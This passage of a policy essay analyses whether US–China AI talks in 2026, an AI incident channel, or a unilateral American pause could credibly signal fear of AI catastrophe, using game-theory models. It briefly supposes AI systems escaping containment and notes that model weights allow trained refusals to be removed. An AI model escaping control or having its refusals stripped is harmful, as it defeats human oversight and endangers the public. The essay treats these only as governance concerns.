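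Trump left some room for rules at home. Asked about working with Democrats, he said he would not veto reasonable safeguards, but objected to measures that he said would destroy trillions of dollars in value, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). But his June order on frontier models was still voluntary.

The firmest American step of those weeks was a restriction on China. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Looser chip controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September, and Washington did the opposite. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new limits to test the détente. In the same interview in which he described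 the military agreement, Bessent said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He evidently feared some uses of AI, but he described a fear of Chinese AI, which an ambitious American government would share.

China's record at home is no better as evidence. In his APEC speech, Xi described AI as an engine of growth and called for its wider adoption. The closest domestic counterpart to his words in Shenzhen was probably the national AI law, which was still only planned. The draft data rules published a week after the meeting were meant to help AI companies. No Chinese rule from those weeks seems to have made "human control" a new duty for developers.

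An ambitious government in either capital could therefore have agreed to everything announced in 2026. A dialogue takes up officials' time but may reveal something useful about the other side. Xi's statements about human control and Trump's support for undefined guardrails committed neither government to anything. The military agreement requires a little more, but few generals would want a machine to start a major operation without them, and outsiders can't easily check whether a human approved one. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why both sides could accept it.

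Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thought both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe. But she told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both had also stressed AI's value in global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". If she is right, both governments could be sincerely concerned and still show very little restraint.

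### What officials can learn in private

A more hopeful view is that Beijing could learn little from the public speeches about what Trump would accept, because his remarks at the UN were partly meant for American voters and technology companies. His Treasury secretary's proposal in New York is harder to explain as a performance, since it went against the president's public line and involved a country that Trump describes as America's main competitor. Roytburg saw the proposal as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match.

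Some historical evidence supports this view. Kennedy's 1963 pledge on nuclear testing followed private letters, whereas American officials suspected that Gorbachev had aimed his testing moratorium at Western public opinion. A private proposal can't win approval from third parties, so the other side can rule out at least that motive.

But an ambitious state's main reason to feign fear is to deceive its rival, and it can do that in a private meeting with that rival. Bessent also described the American proposal in public within days.

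The AI talks took place alongside bargaining over tariffs, farm goods and chips, so officials could learn more from what each side was willing to trade, as Yoder's work suggests. Trump said before the Shenzhen meeting that he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". If he had instead offered to give up some farm sales in return for a limit on dangerous training runs in both countries, Beijing would have learned that he cared more about the danger than about a popular demand at home. Washington would have learned something similar about Xi if he had accepted tighter chip controls in return for such a limit. There is no public sign of either offer, though governments don't usually announce offers that fail.

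Defenders of the talks could reply that rivals have to begin with something easier. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, said that both sides might start with subjects such as farm trade, which "can also build more mutual trust" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts cited in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) similarly valued the September agreements because the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Both arguments are sensible, but they concern the benefits of regular contact, and two ambitious governments would want to avoid an accidental conflict even if neither feared AI catastrophe.

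### The price of an alert

The incident channel could eventually produce better evidence, because a government that uses it has to admit a failure. It might have to tell its main rival that one of its most advanced systems had escaped, what the system could do and which defences had failed. The rival could use that information to embarrass the government or attack the same weakness.

Unlike with tied hands, this burden falls on the honest government, and a dishonest one can avoid it by keeping quiet. Either government can therefore agree to the channel with almost no sacrifice. The agreement may bind them slightly, since a government caught hiding an accident would look worse if it had promised to report it.

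An example with invented figures shows when a warning would reveal that a state fears AI catastrophe. Suppose an AI system escapes, and a state that warns other countries would get their help containing it. A fearful state values that help at 50 and an ambitious one at 10.

| | Accident the rival would not discover | Accident the rival will soon discover |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of admitting it | 30 | 5 |
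| Value of not looking like an attacker | 0 | 40 |
| Net gain to a fearful state from sending an alert | 20 | 85 |
| Net gain to an ambitious state from sending an alert | −20 | 45 |

A state loses less by admitting an accident that will become known anyway. It would report such an accident whether or not it feared AI catastrophe, if only to show that a runaway program in its rival's networks was not a deliberate attack. Only a state that feared catastrophe would report an accident that the other side had little chance of finding, so an alert is persuasive when it concerns an accident of that kind.

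If a secret military AI project went wrong, the American or Chinese government running it might well stay silent, because the truth would expose the project. The Soviet Union stayed silent about the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak. The vague terms of the 2026 agreement would make silence easier, because a government could decide that its accident was not serious enough to count as an incident.

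Neither government is publicly known to have used the channel. This might mean that nothing serious enough has happened, that someone has hidden an accident, or that an alert has gone through in secret. The public may never learn of such an alert, but it could still change the mind of the government that received it.

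## Proposals for a unilateral American pause or restraint pledge

A unilateral American pause would require the United States to give up some of its competitive position in AI, which the Trump–Xi talks did not require of either country. Some American researchers want a pause partly because that sacrifice would show Beijing that Washington was serious. No American government has tried it. The main obstacle is the exploitation dilemma: a longer pause is better evidence of fear because it makes an ambitious government give up more of the lead it wants, but it also gives Chinese companies longer to catch up.

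### Kydd's model of reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) looked for a way past this kind of problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it would rather cooperate with a willing partner than take advantage of it, and untrustworthy if it would rather take advantage. Kydd's central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if such states will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. One of them makes a concession too large for an untrustworthy state to copy, but small enough that the state making it can survive if the other side cheats.

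Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of the model with simple numbers. Two states meet twice, and each time both decide at once whether to cooperate. These are the payoffs at the second meeting:

| Outcome | Trustworthy state | Untrustworthy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It cheats a partner that cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
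| It cooperates and its partner cheats | −1 | −1 |

The payoffs at the first meeting are the same numbers multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake then. Each state believes the other is trustworthy with probability t. Suppose trustworthy states cooperate at the first meeting, and cooperate at the second only if their partner cooperated at the first.

An untrustworthy state that pretends to be trustworthy at first can expect t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α. If it cheats at once, it can expect 2αt. Cheating at once is better when α is greater than 2t. A trustworthy state can expect t(2α + 2) − (1 − t)α from cooperating and αt from holding back, so when t is below one half it cooperates as long as α is less than 2t/(1 − 2t). The first meeting therefore separates the two kinds of state when

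2t < α < 2t/(1 − 2t).

If each side thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is trustworthy, the early stakes can be anything from 0.67 to 2 times the later ones. If the chance is one in ten, the range is only 0.20 to 0.25 times. Kydd was right that some suitable concession always exists, however little trust there is. But when trust is very low, the concession has to be small, and a government has little room for error in choosing its size.

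Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model at Purdue University with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The payoffs made some players trustworthy and others untrustworthy, and players knew only the odds that their partner was trustworthy. As the model predicts, cooperation was a better sign of trustworthiness when the early stakes were higher. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when the early stakes were a fifth of the later ones, but nearly 85 per cent when they were double. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often at the second meeting when the early stakes were between those two levels.

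They still cooperated far less than the model predicts. When trust was low, 60 to 80 per cent of these pairs did not cooperate at the second meeting, even at moderate stakes. Officials have more time and information than students in a laboratory, but Washington still could not count on Beijing to draw the right conclusion from a well-judged concession.

The model also assumes that a state that loses a small bet at the first meeting is just as strong at the second, but a country that lost its AI lead during a pause might never recover it. Yoder and Haynes cite later work that found reassurance is still possible in theory when power is shifting, though harder.

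### Pausing with a twelve-month lead

Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China and expects China to keep developing AI during any American pause. In this invented example, each of the first six months of lead it gives up is worth 5 points to the American government. The last six are worth far more, because losing them would let China catch up. A government that fears AI catastrophe values the added safety at 3 points for each month of pause, while an ambitious government gives it no value. Either government would gain 20 points if others believed that it feared catastrophe.

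| | Three-month pause | Six-month pause | Twelve-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead left afterwards | 9 months | 6 months | None |
| Value of the lead lost | 15 | 30 | 100 |
| Net cost to a fearful government | 6 | 12 | 64 |
| Net cost to an ambitious government | 15 | 30 | 100 |
| Who pauses? | Both | Only the fearful one | Neither |

China would learn nothing from the three-month pause, because an ambitious American government would also accept it to look fearful. The six-month pause is the kind of concession Kydd had in mind, since an ambitious government would be unwilling to give up that much time, but a fearful one would accept it and still keep half its lead. A year would be the most convincing, but neither kind of government would choose it.

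China would also need a rough idea of what the lead was worth to an ambitious American government. If Chinese analysts valued six months at 18 instead of 30, they would expect an ambitious government to pause too, so the pause would prove nothing to them. American officials might then wrongly conclude that nothing could persuade Beijing.

### How a narrower lead changes the danger

In the example so far, China's catching up is only a loss to the United States. It could also change how carefully both countries build AI. The political scientist Robert Trager co-wrote two models of this effect in races for dangerous technology.

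*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each has some research capability and decides how much performance to sacrifice for safety. The danger depends partly on enmity, which is how much each state would mind if the other won, and partly on how decisive the race is. In a decisive race, a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely, so both states are usually more willing to sacrifice safety.

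In the extreme case, the better performer always wins the race and both states know the exact gap in their capabilities. The leader's chance of avoiding disaster is then Δ/η, capped at 1, where Δ is the capability gap and η is enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. With enmity at 0.9 and a gap of 0.6, the risk of disaster is 33 per cent. If the leader paused until the gap had halved to 0.3, the risk after the race resumed would be 67 per cent. On these assumptions, a pause that let a rival catch up would make the world less safe unless researchers used the time to make the technology safer.

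Knowing a rival's progress can increase or reduce the danger. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to win when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is riskier than secrecy only when the race is very decisive. They illustrate the dangers of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories made missiles "like sausages", but never proved it. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. If a paused American AI programme stayed secret, Chinese officials could make a similar mistake and rush to match systems that did not exist.

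In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), states can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. If two states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses a risky technology only if it catches up, so a pause that helped it catch up would add to the danger. But a capable state that lags behind a bitter enemy may risk using a dangerous version of the technology to win, and its catching up would then lower the shared risk.

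American talk of dominance and Chinese complaints about containment suggest considerable enmity, and China's laboratories are highly capable. A narrower American lead might therefore make China more careful, though nobody can measure enmity well enough to be confident of this. The model also implies that making the riskiest technologies safer may tempt states that are not yet using them to start, which can cancel out the benefit or even increase the danger. So a pause that produced better safety methods would not necessarily make both countries safer.

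Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that each state already knows how hostile the other is. Their calculations therefore leave out the main purpose of a signal, which is to change a rival's mind about the sender's motives.

### The objection that China would catch up

American opponents of a pause usually argue more simply that China would not stop. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on this ground in September 2026. Two months earlier, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that American laboratories and policymakers feared a unilateral slowdown would give the lead in AI to China, whose open-weight models were catching up. A pause could also be expensive at home, because roughly 40 per cent of the stock market's value depended on optimism about AI.

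McBride and Thierer (2025) give a fuller version of the argument in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, though they are objecting to international agreements. They argue that if the United States accepts new limits, other countries will catch up or even race ahead. They expect governments to cheat when their security or prosperity is at risk, and think authoritarian ones will never feel bound. Much of this applies with more force to a pause with no conditions on other countries.

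McBride and Thierer also think cheating would be hard to detect. Inspectors could monitor nuclear weapons because the components were scarce, expensive or hard to move. To monitor AI, inspectors would need access to models, data and code that companies and governments are very unlikely to share. McBride and Thierer conclude that it would be "foolish for the United States to tie its own hands".

McBride and Thierer have some historical support, since the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after Nixon gave up the American one. But a unilateral pause is easier to leave than a treaty. An American president who saw China racing ahead could end the pause that day, so the possible loss depends on how long the United States takes to notice China's progress. McBride and Thierer's point about monitoring is therefore more serious than their point about broken promises.

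The objection is also weaker against a short pause than a long one. If the United States had a 12-month lead, a six-month pause would not let China overtake it, even if every Chinese laboratory carried on at full speed. The same pause would let China overtake if the lead were only four months, and American officials cannot be certain how large the lead is.

A deeper disagreement is about what each side wants. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by carrying on while the other stops. In Kydd's model, untrustworthy states have these preferences. Trustworthy states have the preferences of a stag hunt, in which each player prefers joint restraint to winning alone but will not risk being the only one to hold back. A government that expects a reckless race to end in disaster for everyone has preferences closer to those of a stag hunt. If Chinese leaders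 share that fear, they might join a pause instead of exploiting it. If they do not, the critics are right that China would exploit a pause, whatever the United States believes about AI.

### A promise not to use a decisive lead

Patell and Guest consider a promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states. Unlike a pause, this would limit how the government uses AI rather than what it builds. The promise is meant to make war less likely. Powerful AI might give a country a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way by every means of power and to keep doing so indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not sure that this is possible, but a rival that expected it might start a war to prevent it.

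The promise does not depend on fear of losing control, since a government confident that its AI would obey every order could still want to reassure its enemies. Some Americans might call this an undue concession, but Patell and Guest reply that the United States would benefit from avoiding the war. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win.

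They argue that sunk costs cannot make such a promise believable. In an example with invented figures, the United States would lose 30 in a preventive war, and an aggressive American government would gain 100 by using its advantage to crush its rival. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 30 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 130, because it would avoid the war and also keep its chance of gaining 100. It can therefore match any sunk cost that a restrained government would accept. The same holds for any figures, as long as aggression brings some gain.

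Tying hands can work without showing the rival which kind of government it faces. If breaking the promise carried a penalty of more than 100, even an aggressive government would keep it, so the rival could rely on the promise either way.

A penalty that large is hard to find because of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. The penalty must still hurt after AI has made the country much stronger. A sum that looks enormous now could be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. The country's good behaviour before then would prove little.

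The type shift problem, in which a restrained government later turns aggressive, makes matters worse. Trump's repeal of Biden's order illustrates the problem, and power itself might change leaders who had sincerely meant to hold back. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival avoids war only if the chance of such a shift is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being crushed. If it would lose 10 from war and 100 from being crushed, it attacks once it thinks the chance of a shift in the American government is more than 10 per cent.

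### Deposits, machines and Congress

Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising. The United States could place valuable assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its word. But an aggressive government could wait until the last assets were returned and then attack. It might also use its new power to take the assets back by force, although the third party could destroy them as soon as an attack began.

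Their most practical suggestion is to use AI chips as the deposit. The United States would keep many chips in another country and use them remotely, so the deposit could last indefinitely without lying idle. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But Washington is unlikely to accept a deposit large enough to deter an aggressive government, and a small one would not matter to a country on the verge of dominating the world.

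Other measures would make aggression harder. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Special hardware might block certain capabilities, though it could take several years to develop. Engineers might one day build weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. To be reassured, a rival would have to believe that the United States had no secret data centres or unrestricted models, and that an AI system with these limits would not help to build a successor without them. The rival would also know that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals.

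The United States could also change its institutions. Presidents have sometimes used limited force without asking Congress first, so a new law could require them to consult it before a first strike. Patell and Guest warn that the wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a sudden attack by AI weapons. Congress could also demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes, though a rival might take that as a sign that a new weapon was close.

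Patell and Guest do not think any of these near-term measures would be enough alone, but they argue that a combination could be, because a real rival would not be sure that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States would get one, or that it would use that advantage to destroy other states. The measures would only have to reduce the rival's alarm enough to make war look like a bad choice, perhaps just until the rival could catch up.

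The argument for layers is sensible, but it depends on the layers being independent. If three safeguards each have a 30 per cent chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is under 3 per cent. If one president can remove them all, that chance could be as high as 30 per cent. Chips held abroad and laws that only Congress can change would therefore add more protection than another executive-branch policy.

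### If the government fears the technology itself

Patell and Guest's objection to sunk costs is weaker against a pause, because a pause reduces the lead itself. Suppose an ambitious government values a decisive lead at 100 and a fearful one at 20, and a pause would cut the chance of getting that lead from 80 to 30 per cent. Before counting any gain in safety, the ambitious government would lose 50 by pausing and the fearful one 10. If being believed is worth 30 to either government, only the fearful one would pause, so a pause could distinguish the two in a way that spending money could not.

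This advantage disappears if the alternative is war. Suppose China would attack unless the United States paused, and that in a war the American government would lose 30 and its AI programme would end. An ambitious government would then pause too, because pausing would leave it a 30 per cent chance of gaining 100, which is much better than losing 30. A pause is therefore more informative when China's likely response is a modest slowdown than when its leaders are deciding whether to start a war.

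The type shift problem may be worse for a fearful state, because it holds back out of a belief that AI is dangerous, and successful safety research could remove that reason for restraint. If American researchers learned to control powerful AI during a pause, the government might come to value a decisive lead as highly as any ambitious state would. Chinese officials could believe that the United States was afraid and still worry about what it would do once the fear ended. To reassure them, the United States would need to promise restraint in using AI as well as in building it.

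Limits built into models are a poor way for a government to prove that it fears losing control of AI. Such a government doubts that AI systems will reliably follow their instructions, so it can hardly offer those instructions as a guarantee. Patell and Guest acknowledge that locking a rule into every future generation of AI could also make it harder for people to correct dangerous systems. A government with this fear would therefore have a strong reason to refuse to lock one in.

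Chips held abroad are better suited to a pause because the host country could cut their power if the United States used them for a forbidden training run. This would stop the run as well as punish the violation. Congress could also require its own approval before large training runs resumed, a rule that a new president could not cancel alone.

### Designs that lower the risk

A government could begin with a short pause and renew it. In the example of the 12-month lead, an ambitious government would copy a three-month pause because it would lose 15 by pausing and gain 20 by being believed. If China did not believe the United States until it had renewed the pause for another three months, an ambitious government would lose 30 by copying, more than it would gain. A fearful government would lose only 12 over the same six months. It could also stop after three months, with nine months of its lead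 left, if China was gaining faster than expected. But China would have an incentive to keep asking for another renewal.

A conditional pause would end if China trained a model above an agreed level of capability. That condition would protect the American lead, but it would also make the pause easier to copy for a government that does not fear catastrophe. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* describes the same problem for a state trying to judge another's motives. If the state reliably rewards cooperation and punishes its absence, even hostile governments have a good reason to cooperate, so their cooperation reveals less about them. If China matched every American pause month for month, the American lead would not shrink, and even an ambitious American government could willingly take part. The world might be safer for a while, but Beijing would have little new evidence about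 American motives.

For a pause to prove anything, outsiders must be able to check it. Otherwise an ambitious government could announce a six-month halt, go on training in secret and lose nothing. Checking would require monitors inside data centres. The work of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests limiting what those monitors publish, because in a close and decisive race, revealing how capable each side's models are could make both cut corners when the pause ended. Monitors could reduce that danger by checking how the chips are used without testing the models.

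| Design | What China could gain | Would an ambitious government copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| One three-month pause | Up to 3 months | Yes |
| Three months, renewed once, with no credit until the end | Up to 6 months | No |
| Pause that ends if China passes a threshold | Little, if Washington notices quickly | Probably |
| Six-month pause that nobody can check | Up to 6 months if it is honest | Yes, by cheating |
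| Six-month pause with monitors | Up to 6 months | No |

The most sensible plan would probably be a monitored three-month pause, renewed once regardless of what China did and after that only if China also stopped. The six unconditional months would give evidence that the US government fears catastrophe, and the condition on later renewals would limit what the United States lost if China kept going.

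Such a plan works best while the lead is long. In the example, a pause of between four and nearly seven months would separate a fearful government from an ambitious one. If the lead had already fallen to six months, each remaining month of it would be worth about 12 instead of 5, and the pause would have to last about seven to ten weeks. A slightly shorter pause would not separate the two governments, and a slightly longer one would leave even a fearful government worse off.
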